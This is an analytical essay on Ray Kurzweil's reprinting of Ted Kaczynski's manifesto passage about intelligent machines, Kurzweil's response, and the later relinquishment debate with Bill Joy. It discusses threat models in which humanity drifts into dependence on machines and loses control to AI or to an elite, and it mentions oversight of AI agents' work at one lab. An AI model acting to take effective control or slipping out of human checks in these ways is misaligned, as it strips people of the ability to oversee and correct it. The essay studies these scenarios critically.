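# Ray Kurzweil's quotation of Ted Kaczynski in "The Age of Spiritual Machines"

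## Kaczynski's passage and how Kurzweil's book presented it

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that computers would overtake human intelligence in the 21st century. Midway through the book he reprinted three paragraphs on intelligent machines by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and named him only after the last line. Kurzweil agreed with much of Kaczynski's diagnosis but rejected his remedy of abandoning industrial technology. The quotation alarmed the computer scientist Bill Joy. The argument that followed, over whether people should or could give up dangerous research, later became part of the debate about the risks of AI.

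### The bomber and the inventor

Kaczynski was a mathematician who left academic life for a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 24, according to the FBI (2008). In June 1995 he sent a 35,000-word essay to two newspapers under the initials FC. He offered to stop killing, though not necessarily to stop destroying property, if one of them printed it within three months (The New York Times, *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand*, 1995). The Washington Post printed it that September, at the request of Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI. It ran as an eight-page supplement outside the news sections, according to the editor's note in the Post's online version, *The Unabomber Trial*. Kaczynski's brother recognised the ideas and phrasing, and agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998,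 received a life sentence and died in prison in 2023.

Kaczynski's essay, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which he wrote as FC (1995), soon became known as "the manifesto". Kaczynski argued that the Industrial Revolution had been a disaster for the human race, that no reform could stop the industrial system from depriving people of dignity and autonomy, and that people should therefore overthrow it. Kurzweil quoted paragraphs 172 to 174, from a late chapter called "The Future". In paragraph 171, Kaczynski supposes that industrial society survives the next several decades, gets the bugs out and runs smoothly. He then asks what kind of society that would be, so his complaint in the quoted passage applies even if the technology works well.

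Kurzweil came to the same question as an inventor. His companies had produced a machine that read print aloud to blind people, a synthesizer that imitated a grand piano, and dictation software. He based his book on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that technological progress speeds up exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. By his figures, computer speed doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every year by the late 1990s. He also estimated that the best computers of the day were about a million times simpler than a human brain, give or take a factor of ten or a hundred. Twenty doublings is roughly a millionfold increase, so at one doubling a year the gap would close in about twenty years, and Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's memory and speed around 2020. If he had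 the gap wrong by a factor of a hundred, the date would move by less than seven years. He expected the software to take longer, and thought that scanning and copying the brain's circuits was one way to get it. By 2099, he expected no clear line between people and computers.

A Publishers Weekly reviewer called the vision in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* utopian, which makes Kaczynski an odd person to quote in it. Kurzweil (2002) later said he decided to focus on the dangers of technology in this book because critics had faulted his first book for paying too little attention to them.

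### Drift into dependence

Kaczynski begins by supposing that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can, that large, organised systems of machines do all the work, and that human effort becomes unnecessary. Kurzweil treated this supposition as a forecast, since he expected machines to surpass any particular human skill. Readers who have accepted Kurzweil's argument up to that point have therefore already accepted Kaczynski's premise.

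The passage then considers separate cases depending on who makes the decisions. In the first, machines make them without human oversight. Kaczynski declines to guess how the machines would behave and says only that humanity would be at their mercy. He anticipates the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to hand over so much power, and answers that people "might easily" drift into such dependence that they have no practical choice but to accept what the machines decide. He does not predict that people would give up power voluntarily or that machines would revolt.

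In Kaczynski's scenario, people gradually let machines make more decisions as society grows more complex and machines grow more intelligent, because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently, and the machines are in effective control. People cannot switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

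Kaczynski's argument does not depend on the machines having ambitions or hostility, or on the people being lazy or deceived. For example, a power company might let software balance its grid. (This example is not Kaczynski's.) The software does the job better, blackouts become rarer, and the company would be wrong to refuse it. Over the years, the company adds generators and customers that only the software can coordinate, while the engineers who once balanced the grid by hand retire. Each step is sensible, and no one ever votes to give up control. Yet the company can no longer run the grid without the software, and it can hardly tell whether the software is running it well. Kaczynski claims that a whole society could reach this position in the same way.

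His conclusion depends on people losing both the competence to judge the machines' decisions and the ability to turn the machines off. If they lost only the competence, they could still turn the machines off and accept a poorer life. They could also keep steering machines they were unable to turn off, as long as they understood the machines' decisions.

The weakest point in the argument is the phrase "better results". People who value control could count its loss as one of the results, and could keep manual backups, spare staff or a rule that machines advise and people decide. Kaczynski has to assume that they will instead judge each delegation separately, when the gain is immediate and the added dependence looks small. That is a plausible account of how organisations adopt software, but he offers no evidence for it. He also leaves out competition, which would strengthen his case, since a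 firm or government that insists on slower human decisions may lose to one that does not. And he claims only that drift into dependence could easily happen, so a few examples of prudent organisations with working backups would not refute him.

### The elite and the power process

If people keep control of the machines, Kaczynski writes, the average man may still run his own car or personal computer, but control of large systems will rest with a tiny elite, "just as it is today, but with two differences". Better techniques will give the elite more control over everyone else, and the masses will be superfluous because human work will no longer be needed.

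The more serious of these changes is that the masses become superfluous. Past elites, however cruel, needed farmhands, soldiers and factory workers, which gave ordinary people some leverage. Kaczynski does not say this explicitly, but it explains why the outcomes he describes next depend on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might exterminate the mass of humanity. A humane one might use propaganda, or psychological and biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until the masses die out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" (the manifesto opens with a long attack on leftists) might act as good shepherds, who would meet everyone's physical needs, raise children in psychologically hygienic conditions, give each person a wholesome hobby, and send the dissatisfied for "treatment".

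Kaczynski compares the people in the shepherds' world to domestic animals, though many readers would find that world tolerable and some would find it rather good. His reason comes from a theory much earlier in the manifesto. He holds that people have a need, probably biological, for what he calls the power process: they must pursue goals that take real effort and attain at least some of them. Most people also need autonomy, meaning that they direct the effort themselves, alone or in a small group. He divides human drives into those that take minimal effort to satisfy, those that take serious effort, and those that cannot be satisfied whatever a person does. The power process consists of satisfying the second kind. In his view, people become frustrated and depressed when too many of their drives cannot be satisfied, and bored when everything comes easily.

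His evidence consists mostly of examples. He says a man who could have anything by wishing for it would enjoy himself at first and then grow demoralised, and that leisured aristocracies tend to become decadent. Some aristocrats escape this by inventing goals, as Emperor Hirohito did when he took up marine biology and became distinguished in it. Kaczynski called such pursuits surrogate activities and thought that many if not most people find them less satisfying than real goals. The wholesome hobby in the passage is a surrogate activity that the elite, acting as shepherds, provides. With every physical need met, life becomes so purposeless that the elite must engineer people, either to remove their need for the power process or to divert it into something harmless. Kaczynski concedes that such people might be happy, but says they would not be free.

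That is weak support for a broad claim about human nature, and Hirohito and chess both count somewhat against it. People kept playing chess enthusiastically after a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If the goals people set themselves satisfy them well enough, nobody has to engineer them, and the purposelessness largely disappears. The complaint about freedom still holds, because the majority would depend on the will of an elite that it could neither remove nor bargain with.

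Kurzweil had opened his book with a version of the same worry. He recalled an episode of the television series *The Twilight Zone* in which a dead gambler wins every game, thinks he is in heaven, grows sick of winning, and learns that he is in hell. Kurzweil asked whether people have the psychological capacity for all the good things to come. "Probably not," he answered, and added that this might change as well. Both men thought human psychology as it is was poorly suited to abundance, and both expected people to alter that psychology, a change Kaczynski dreaded.

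### How the quotation looks in the book

The passage opens a section called "The New Luddite Challenge", in the chapter on the year 1999. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and the word now covers anyone who opposes new technology. The passage fits the subject of the chapter. Kurzweil's chapter summary begins by saying that few people would have noticed if all computers had stopped working in 1960, but that this was no longer true in 1999.

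Just before the heading, Kurzweil tells the story of his companies in the first person. Near the end he hopes that computers will eliminate the handicaps of disability and expand human creativity, and he closes by praising the people who worked with him. The quotation starts directly beneath the heading, without an introduction, with the words "First let us postulate". Theodore Kaczynski's name appears about 600 words later, after the line about domestic animals.

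Kurzweil puts Kaczynski's name after the quotation, which is normal and is also how he credits the short epigraphs in other chapters. Readers see a one-line epigraph and its author together, but here they read a complete argument before reaching the name. Kaczynski's use of "we" adds to the confusion, because a phrase like "What we do suggest" sounds like Kurzweil until the reader sees who wrote it.

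In his essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) described a further delay, writing that "you don't discover until you turn the page" who the author is. His account is the only evidence for the page turn in the printed book. A copy that circulates online has been re-typeset, so its layout neither confirms nor contradicts him. In that copy, a page ends partway through the second paragraph, and the name is on the same page as the last line.

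Kurzweil then turns to the weavers of Nottingham. Ten paragraphs later, he mentions Kaczynski again and identifies the manifesto by title. Few American readers probably needed that explanation a year after Kaczynski's guilty plea. Holding back the name treats the argument fairly, because it lets readers weigh the reasoning before they think of the murders. It also makes the murderer's identity a surprise. At the end of the chapter, Kurzweil defends quoting Kaczynski at such length, but he does not discuss where he put the name.

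Kurzweil quotes paragraphs 172 to 174 apparently in full, without their numbers. The online copy differs from the Post's text of FC in four small places, all in paragraph 173, and none of the differences affects the meaning. It has "all the power" for "all power", "more of their decisions" for "more and more of their decisions", and "turn the machines off" for "turn the machine off", and it omits an "as" before "machines become".

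### The paragraphs Kurzweil left out

"First let us postulate" introduces the first of two cases. The second comes in paragraph 175, where Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists fail to develop artificial intelligence. In that case, machines still take over the simpler tasks, and a growing number of less able people find no work. Those who keep their jobs need more and more training and must be ever more reliable, conforming and docile, like "cells of a giant organism". The system engineers these people too, or channels their competitiveness into an endless contest for positions that very few will reach.

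The most important omission is paragraph 175. In the manifesto, people lose their freedom whether or not AI arrives, because Kaczynski's target is the industrial system as a whole. Without that paragraph, the passage reads as a warning about AI in particular, and a reader could wrongly suppose that safe AI, or no AI, would have satisfied him.

In paragraph 176 Kaczynski combines elements of his other scenarios. Machines do most of the work of practical importance, and people keep busy by shining one another's shoes, driving one another about in taxis, making handicrafts and waiting at one another's tables. He thought this a contemptible end for the human race and expected people to turn to drugs, crime, cults and hate groups unless someone engineered them to tolerate it. This is the closest of his scenarios to an ordinary economic forecast, since it requires neither a murderous elite nor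 machines that nobody can switch off. It also depends the most on his theory of the power process. The people in it have jobs and company and lack only work that matters, so a reader who doubts that theory has little reason to fear it.

Kaczynski gives his verdict in paragraph 179, a single sentence saying it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences". The tone is much calmer in paragraphs 172 to 174, where he works through his cases so evenly that a reader could take him for a worried engineer. The verdict does not follow from those paragraphs. Even if a fully automated society would be unfree, someone who prefers collapse has to weigh the loss of freedom against the hunger and death that collapse would bring, and Kaczynski admits near the start of the manifesto that a breakdown would be "very painful". Kurzweil left the sentence out of the quotation, but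 later in the section he described the remedy in his own words, as a return to nature, and rejected it.

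## Kurzweil's answer in 1999

Kurzweil replied to the passage in eleven paragraphs of main text and then in a dialogue with an imagined reader, which closes the chapter. Most of the main text concerns the Luddites and the growth of American employment. He turns only near the end to what people should do once machines outdo them, and he answers that they should merge with the machines.

### Lost jobs and new ones

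Kurzweil tells the Luddites' story with some sympathy. In his account, weaving families in Nottingham made a modest but comfortable living from stockings and lace, until textile machines ended their trade and economic power passed to the machines' owners. In 1812 the weavers formed a secret society under a legendary leader, General Ned Ludd, and many factory owners met their demands. At first they mostly attacked machines. After bloody clashes later that year, the government imprisoned and hanged prominent members, and the movement dissolved.

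Kurzweil grants that the new jobs in designing and building machines were little comfort to the weavers, since nobody retrained them. He had faced a similar complaint from the musicians' union when advertising agencies began using his synthesizers instead of live musicians. His side answered that makers of cheap industrial films, who used to rely on prerecorded music, were now using original music played on synthesizers. He says the argument failed because the synthesizer players tended not to belong to the union.

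His case for automation therefore rests on aggregate figures. In 1870, 12 million Americans had jobs, about a third of the civilian population. By 1998, 126 million did, which he gives as two thirds. Output per head, in constant 1958 dollars, rose from $530 to at least ten times that. The share of adults with a high-school diploma rose from 2 percent to over 80 percent, and the number of college students from 52,000 to 15 million.

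The two employment shares seem to be based on different populations. Twelve million is a third of 36 million, which is close to the whole US population in 1870. But 126 million is two thirds of 189 million, and the country had about 270 million people in 1998, so Kurzweil probably left out children in the later year. As a share of the whole population, employment rose from about a third to a little under half, and much of the increase came from women taking paid jobs. His main point, that more than a century of automation did not reduce the amount of paid work, still holds.

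These figures answer the Luddites well but not the passage, because Kaczynski supposes that machines do everything better than people, which leaves a displaced worker no better job to move to. They would count for more against paragraph 175, which Kurzweil left out, where AI fails and machines still push less able people out of work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), an academic paper on how people could lose influence to AI by small steps, explains why the past may be a bad guide here. Earlier technologies made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved into more complex roles, but AI may be able to fill those roles too. The paper illustrates a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it has taken over the last. If that is right, people can't use a long record of rising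 wages to predict whether wages will collapse.

Kurzweil writes that automation removes jobs at the bottom of the "skill ladder" and adds jobs at the top, and that this is why Americans were spending ten times as much per person on public schools as a century earlier. He recognizes a gap in this argument and asks what happens when jobs require skills beyond most people's abilities, and finally beyond any human's.

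### Merging with the technology

Kurzweil answers that the ladder will keep rising, that education "can only accomplish so much", and that people will have to merge with computers to gain competence from them. He gives no details in this section, but later in the book he forecasts direct connections between brains and computers by 2029, with implants that improve perception, memory and reasoning.

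This does address the drift into dependence on machines. Kaczynski's argument holds only if human ability stays roughly the same while machines improve. If the engineers at a power company could think as fast as the software that balances the grid, they could once again check its decisions and take the work back if they disliked the results.

Kurzweil knew that this answer works only if the merged beings still count as human. In his prologue he predicts that human beings will no longer be the most intelligent entities on the planet within a century, then takes it back because its truth depends on how one defines "human". He expected that definition to become the main political and philosophical issue of the century.

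The issue could get awkward under Kurzweil's own estimates. He expected $1,000 of computing in 2029 to match about a thousand human brains. If a woman connected that much computing to her brain, only about a thousandth of her total computing capacity would be biological. The machine part might then make most of her decisions, because it makes them better. She has lost nothing if she is the whole combination, but if she is only the biological part, the drift into dependence on machines is now happening inside her head.

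Kaczynski had already considered re-engineered humans, in paragraphs that Kurzweil did not reprint. Writing as FC, he predicts in paragraph 177 that if the industrial system survives another 40 to 100 years, people will depend on large organisations more than ever, and the system will have engineered many of their physical and mental qualities. He thinks that within a few centuries neither the human race nor any other important organism will exist in its present form, because genetic engineers will have no reason to stop at any particular point. In paragraph 178 he adds that technology is creating surroundings to which natural selection has not adapted people. They will be adapted either through re-engineering or through slow and painful natural selection, and he considers re-engineering far more likely. Directly afterwards, he calls for dumping the system.

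Kurzweil's solution appears in the manifesto as one of the harms, but readers of the quotation alone would not know it. However, Kaczynski mainly fears changes that make people docile enough for the system, whereas Kurzweil wants changes that let people understand and do more. By Kaczynski's own theory of the power process, a more capable person who chose harder goals and reached some of them should be better off.

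Much then depends on whether people could refuse to merge with machines. In paragraph 156, Kaczynski argues that an optional technology often stops being optional once enough people use it. His example is a programme that makes children enthusiastic about studying. Once most children have gone through it, parents are almost forced to enrol a child who would otherwise grow up unemployable. Kurzweil similarly expects that by 2099, people without implants will be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with people who have them. Anyone who declined to merge would live under decisions they could not understand, as the quoted passage warned.

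### The elite

In this section, Kurzweil does not directly answer Kaczynski's other case, in which a tiny elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else. He observes that the owners of the textile machines gained the weavers' economic power, but he does not ask who will own the intelligent machines. He says greater wealth has made society better able to help people in need, but this addresses only poverty, and Kaczynski's elite would also feed everyone if they acted as "good shepherds".

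In the next chapter, Kurzweil forecasts that by 2009 rising skill requirements will have left an underclass far behind, and that public assistance and general affluence will have "politically neutralized" it. For 2019 he expects enough prosperity to house and feed this group easily, along with continuing disputes about responsibility and opportunity. He predicts these conditions without recommending them, but they are uncomfortably close to Kaczynski's scenario of an elite acting as shepherds to everyone else, without the psychological engineering.

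Kurzweil could have used his law of accelerating returns to argue that computing becomes too cheap for any elite to keep to itself. That would only partly answer Kaczynski, who attributes the elite's power to its control of the large systems.

### The return to nature

Kurzweil expected the Luddite issue to broaden in the 21st century from livelihoods to the essential nature of human beings. He did not expect the movement to do any better than before, because it had no workable alternative. Kaczynski, he says, makes a compelling case about the damage from industrialisation, but his proposed return to nature is neither compelling nor feasible, because too little nature is left and there are too many people. "For better or worse," he concludes, "we're stuck with technology."

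In paragraph 167 of the manifesto, Kaczynski acknowledges that the world's population can no longer feed itself without advanced technology, and that many people will die if the system breaks down suddenly. He expects even a gradual breakdown to be chaotic and to involve much suffering. Survivors would live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters. Kurzweil objects that the present population could not live this way, but Kaczynski already concedes this. They disagree about whether ending the industrial system would justify mass death.

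Kaczynski gives several reasons for accepting the deaths that a collapse would cause. He values freedom and dignity above a long life, he doubts that the system's survival would cause less suffering than its collapse, and he argues that a larger system will collapse more disastrously, so an early breakdown might reduce the toll. But that last reason does not apply to the smoothly running society the passage describes, because no collapse is coming there. Every death would be for the sake of freedom, and most of those who died would never have agreed to it. Kurzweil does not raise this objection, which is stronger than the one about feasibility.

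### The dialogue with the reader

The reader in the closing dialogue has no name, and her lines are in capital letters. Some accounts call her Molly, the name Kurzweil uses for her in the dialogue at the end of the following chapter, when she is ten years older and speaking from 2009.

The reader asks why Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski. Kurzweil answers that the manifesto is as persuasive as anything written on the alienation, social dislocation and environmental injury of the technological age. He also cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who found its language "clear, precise and calm". The reader objects that making a murderer the spokesman of the Luddites discredits them. Kurzweil calls the objection legitimate, and says he could defend the long quotation as an example of violent Ludditism, which he thinks may well return in the new century. The reader doubts that this was the whole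 reason, and Kurzweil admits that he was surprised how much of the manifesto he agreed with.

The admission is more convincing than the defence. The passage makes more sense as an argument Kurzweil took seriously than as a specimen of violent Ludditism, because it does not call on anyone to attack machines or the people who build them. The only violence it describes is what a ruthless elite might do to everyone else.

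When the reader returns to the murders, Kurzweil says that Kaczynski's tactics deserve condemnation and punishment and that he is glad Kaczynski is behind bars. He adds that terrorism unfortunately works. The reader thinks it only makes the terrorist's ideas look crazy. Kurzweil replies that people do react that way, but that they also think a man who went to such extremes must feel strongly, so perhaps a more moderate version of his views is legitimate. This may accurately describe how people respond, but the strength of a killer's feelings is no evidence for his claims. Kurzweil also does not consider whether reprinting the passage adds to the effect he regrets.

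Kurzweil quotes with approval Kaczynski's paragraph on technology as a unified system, but says he disagrees with Kaczynski's judgment that the bad parts outweigh the good. He doesn't think this judgment is crazy, and he allows that humanity may come to regret its technological path. He thinks the potential gains are worth the risk, but calls this "a belief" that he cannot easily demonstrate. The gains include wealth, health and longer lives, but he cares most about expanding the mind and creating knowledge, which he calls "an essential spiritual quest". When the reader asks whether we are to risk the survival of the human race for this, he answers, "Yeah, basically," and then points out that it is the material gains that are drawing society along.

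The two men's remaining disagreement is about values. Kurzweil would risk human survival for knowledge, while Kaczynski would accept mass death for freedom. Unlike Kurzweil, Kaczynski also killed people, but neither explains why those who don't share his priorities should bear the danger. The dialogue ends on whether anyone can steer progress that Kurzweil considers inexorable.

### Drift into dependence, restated

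Kurzweil makes his largest concession early in the dialogue, when the reader asks whether people aren't already as dependent on computers as the passage describes. "We are certainly there with regard to the dependence," he replies, but not yet with regard to the machines' intelligence. Kaczynski's conclusion needs both, and Kurzweil expected the intelligence within a few decades, based on his own law of accelerating returns. His forecast for 2019 is very close to the drift Kaczynski describes. Machine intelligence would be present throughout civilisation and "designed to be outwardly subservient to apparent human control". A human would still have to be legally responsible for every decision, but people would make few decisions without consulting a machine.

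Kulveit and colleagues give the argument the detail it lacked in both books. Like Kaczynski, they do not assume that machines seize power. They ask why economies, states and cultures mostly serve people today. This is partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems depend on people. Labour has received about 60 percent of US national output for over a century, and governments rely on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them as a result.

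The paper also considers competition, which Kaczynski left out and which pressures countries as well as firms to let AI make decisions. People can't count on one institution to correct another, either. For example, if the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kaczynski treated control by machines and control by an elite as separate cases, but in the paper the same loss of leverage can lead to either. Politicians who nominally rule may themselves rely on AI to advise them and draft their laws.

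In a milder version of the outcome, people stay rich while their influence shrinks, so the prosperity in Kurzweil's statistics would not rule it out. In a worse version they live "like cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. They clearly resemble Kaczynski's domestic animals, but the remedies are very different. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence, limit AI's influence and strengthen people's control over institutions, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. Kaczynski's passage has the same weakness, since he simply postulates that the computer scientists succeed.

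Delegation to AI can grow quickly where AI is good at the work. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. The share was under 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude models themselves rated tasks drawn from the company's internal records, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

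The estimate measures how much work is delegated, but Kaczynski's argument also requires that people depend on the machines. Anthropic's staff could presumably take the work back, though they would then move more slowly than their competitors. But their ability to check the work is already stretched. IT之家 reports that monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of them go to a human reviewer.

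## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and Kurzweil's replies up to 2005

The dispute between Kurzweil and Joy began in a hotel bar at Lake Tahoe in the autumn of 1998, after both had spoken at a technology conference. Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was sitting with the philosopher John Searle, who had just debated Kurzweil on whether a machine could be conscious. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, writes that he had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction and was surprised to hear someone he respected argue that they were close. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, remembers trying to explain the issue of consciousness to Joy, who cared instead about the dangers the book described.

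### What Joy made of the passage

The passage troubled Joy more than anything else in the preprint. He reprinted all three paragraphs in Wired in April 2000, under Kurzweil's heading, and named Kaczynski immediately afterwards. He called Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. But he thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite was not enough to dismiss the argument, and he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He showed friends the passage in Kurzweil's book and watched how they reacted when they found out who had written it.

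Joy's concession covers only three paragraphs of the manifesto, but others later applied it more broadly. The publisher's note in *Technological Slavery*, a collection of Kaczynski's writings, replaces "this single passage" in Joy's sentence with "[Kaczynski's writing]". The note also omits the sentence about murderous actions without an ellipsis.

Joy read the passage as a case of unintended consequences, like the resistant bacteria that came from overusing antibiotics. He also raised the possibility of competition between humans and robots, which Kaczynski had left out. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which died out within a few thousand years once placental mammals could walk down from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space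 until people could not afford to live. He acknowledged that governments could tax the robots' output to give people a high standard of living, perhaps for a long while.

Joy then flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, about Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. But a drift into dependence would also be gradual, and people would get used to that too, so his answer can only reassure someone who already likes where the changes lead.

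### Where Joy leaves Kaczynski

Joy mainly feared that new technologies could produce things that copy themselves, a danger the Kaczynski passage doesn't mention. He saw this danger in genetics, nanotechnology (building machines and materials atom by atom) and robotics, which includes AI, and he called the three GNR. A bomb goes off once, but a single engineered virus or molecule-sized robot could become billions. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy expected GNR to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups.

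Joy returns to Kaczynski as an example. He recalls a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, takes revenge with a plague, and he remarks that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. In the passage Kurzweil quotes, Kaczynski warns that a machine system or a tiny elite will hold too much power over individuals. Joy worries about individuals who, like Kaczynski but with better tools, have too much power over everyone else. The two fears call for opposite remedies, because spreading a technology widely weakens an elite but arms lone attackers.

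Kaczynski saw that Joy's concern differed from his own. In *Forward to Technological Slavery*, he groups Joy with the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner as people worried mainly about physical disaster and about machines replacing humans, and he turns to other writers to discuss the damage to human dignity. This is a little unfair to Joy, who says near the end of his essay that people need meaningful challenges to be happy, an idea close to Kaczynski's "power process". But Joy also believed that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably, and he wanted to keep its benefits.

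Joy's proposals would do little about the drift into dependence on machines, because a company can come to depend on software that never copies itself and is of no use to terrorists.

### Relinquishment

Joy first considered two alternatives to relinquishment, colonising space and building shields against the new technologies. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Eric Drexler, whose books had made nanotechnology famous, had proposed a shield that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy any dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could stop it from attacking the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also doubted that anyone could build shields against genetic engineering or robotics in time, and thought that developing them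 would be at least as dangerous as the threats.

That left relinquishment, which Joy defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He was encouraged by the American decision to give up biological weapons and wanted a similar system of verification. It would have to be far larger because companies, not military laboratories, were developing GNR. Inspectors would need access to computer networks as well as buildings, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, and Joy suggested new protections for intellectual property in return. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so seriously harmed them personally.

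Joy acknowledged that the main difficulty was verification, which gets harder the more a forbidden activity looks like a permitted one. Work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics does not divide neatly into military and commercial.

Joy never listed what scientists should give up. He said people might understand what to relinquish if they could first agree, as a species, on what they wanted. He clearly did not oppose all genetic engineering, since he thought golden rice, which scientists had modified to supply vitamin A, was probably good if developed with care. But readers had to guess how much he wanted to stop, and Kurzweil assumed it was a lot.

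### Three levels of giving things up

Kurzweil replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril*, published in the magazine Interactive Week in October 2000. He agreed that the dangers were real, and said that he often ended up defending Joy against sceptics at public debates. He objected to Joy's remedy, which he took to be a halt to research in broad fields such as nanotechnology.

Kurzweil accepted that some relinquishment was right and asked at what level. Kaczynski would renounce all technology, which Kurzweil considered neither desirable nor feasible. Giving up whole fields was less sweeping, but he thought it equally untenable. He favoured "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up specific dangerous applications while keeping the field. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical things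 that can replicate in a natural environment.

The 2005 book keeps this scheme and much of the wording, but the environmentalist Bill McKibben replaces Joy as the example of someone who wants to ban whole fields. McKibben held that the world already had enough technology. Kurzweil reports a private e-mail in which Joy said that he had never intended a broad ban and that the emphasis should be on limiting technologies that are "too dangerous". Kurzweil writes that "many people" had understood Joy to be calling for a broad ban, but does not mention that his own published writing had interpreted Joy the same way.

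Joy's clarification only partly fits his essay. The essay does refer to technologies that are too dangerous, but the same sentence also talks about limiting the pursuit of knowledge. The examples Kurzweil relays in 2005 are much narrower. They are a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology and a rule against publishing the gene sequences of pathogens on the internet. Kurzweil accepted both, with exceptions to the ban. By then Joy was a venture capitalist who invested in nanotechnology, and he may have changed his mind as well as been misread. In a blurb for the 2005 book, he still counts himself among those who differ from Kurzweil on "the balance of promise and peril".

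### The case against banning whole fields

Kurzweil argues that nobody could ban nanotechnology on its own, because miniaturisation in many industries is leading to it. A government would have to stop nearly all technical progress, which he can imagine only a worldwide totalitarian state doing. Even that state would probably fail, he says, because the work would continue underground, where the least responsible people would have most of the expertise. Meanwhile, responsible scientists would lack the tools to develop defences, and people would go on suffering from diseases that the banned research might have cured. He says, for example, that the United States loses a million lives for each year it delays treatments for heart disease.

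The underground argument is convincing for biology. By Kurzweil's account, an ordinary college laboratory already had the means to create dangerous pathogens, and a small group could work in secret. The argument is much less convincing for nanotechnology, because in 2000 he thought self-replicating machines were at least one decade away and probably more than two. An underground group would have to do the remaining research without journals, open suppliers or trained recruits. Joy observed that ideas cannot be put back in the box once they are out, which is a reason to act before the discovery.

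Kurzweil cites computer viruses to support his argument about defences. They were a new kind of self-replicating program, and many people feared they would wreck the networks they spread through. He says programmers contained them because the necessary knowledge was widely available and nobody regulated the industry. He anticipates the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replies that people would be less willing to release deadly ones and that society would respond to them more forcefully. The first point does not apply to the people Joy was worried about, who want to kill.

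The argument from suffering is strong against Kaczynski and McKibben, but it barely applies to Joy's narrower examples, because cancer patients don't need machines that can multiply in the wild.

### Paragraph 121

Kurzweil returned to the manifesto to support his case against banning fields of technology. In paragraph 121, Kaczynski writes that modern technology is a unified system whose parts depend on one another, so nobody can get rid of the bad parts and keep the good ones. His example is medicine, which progresses only if chemistry, physics, biology and computer science do, and which needs equipment so expensive that only a rich and technologically advanced society can supply it.

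Kurzweil had first used this paragraph in 1999, in the dialogue that closes his chapter. There he named Kaczynski before quoting him and gave the opening sentence in full, including the statement that industrial society cannot be reformed "in favor of freedom". He commented "So far, so good" and then said where he disagreed. As far as his published replies show, he first reused the paragraph in October 2000, in *Promise and Peril*. In that version an ellipsis replaces "in favor of freedom", and Kurzweil introduces the quotation with "One observer wrote" and names Kaczynski only afterwards. The 2005 version is almost identical, except that he says the observer is, "again", Ted Kaczynski.

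The late naming has less effect than it did with the passage, because in both texts Kurzweil names Kaczynski shortly before the quotation, when condemning his tactics. The ellipsis matters more because it changes the meaning of the sentence. Kaczynski wrote that a society cannot keep its technology and also restore people's freedom. Without the missing words, the sentence means that industrial society cannot be reformed at all. Kurzweil did not believe that, since he was arguing for guidelines, regulators and better defences. He endorsed only the point that benefits and risks are deeply entangled.

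The cut also changes what counts as a "bad part". In the manifesto, the bad parts are whatever takes away people's control over their lives, and they can result directly from the good parts. Kaczynski's next example is a cure for diabetes, which would let people with genes for the disease survive and pass them on until society had to turn to eugenics or genetic engineering. In Kurzweil's chapter, the bad parts are engineered plagues and runaway machines, which are easier to separate from medicine than a gradual loss of freedom is.

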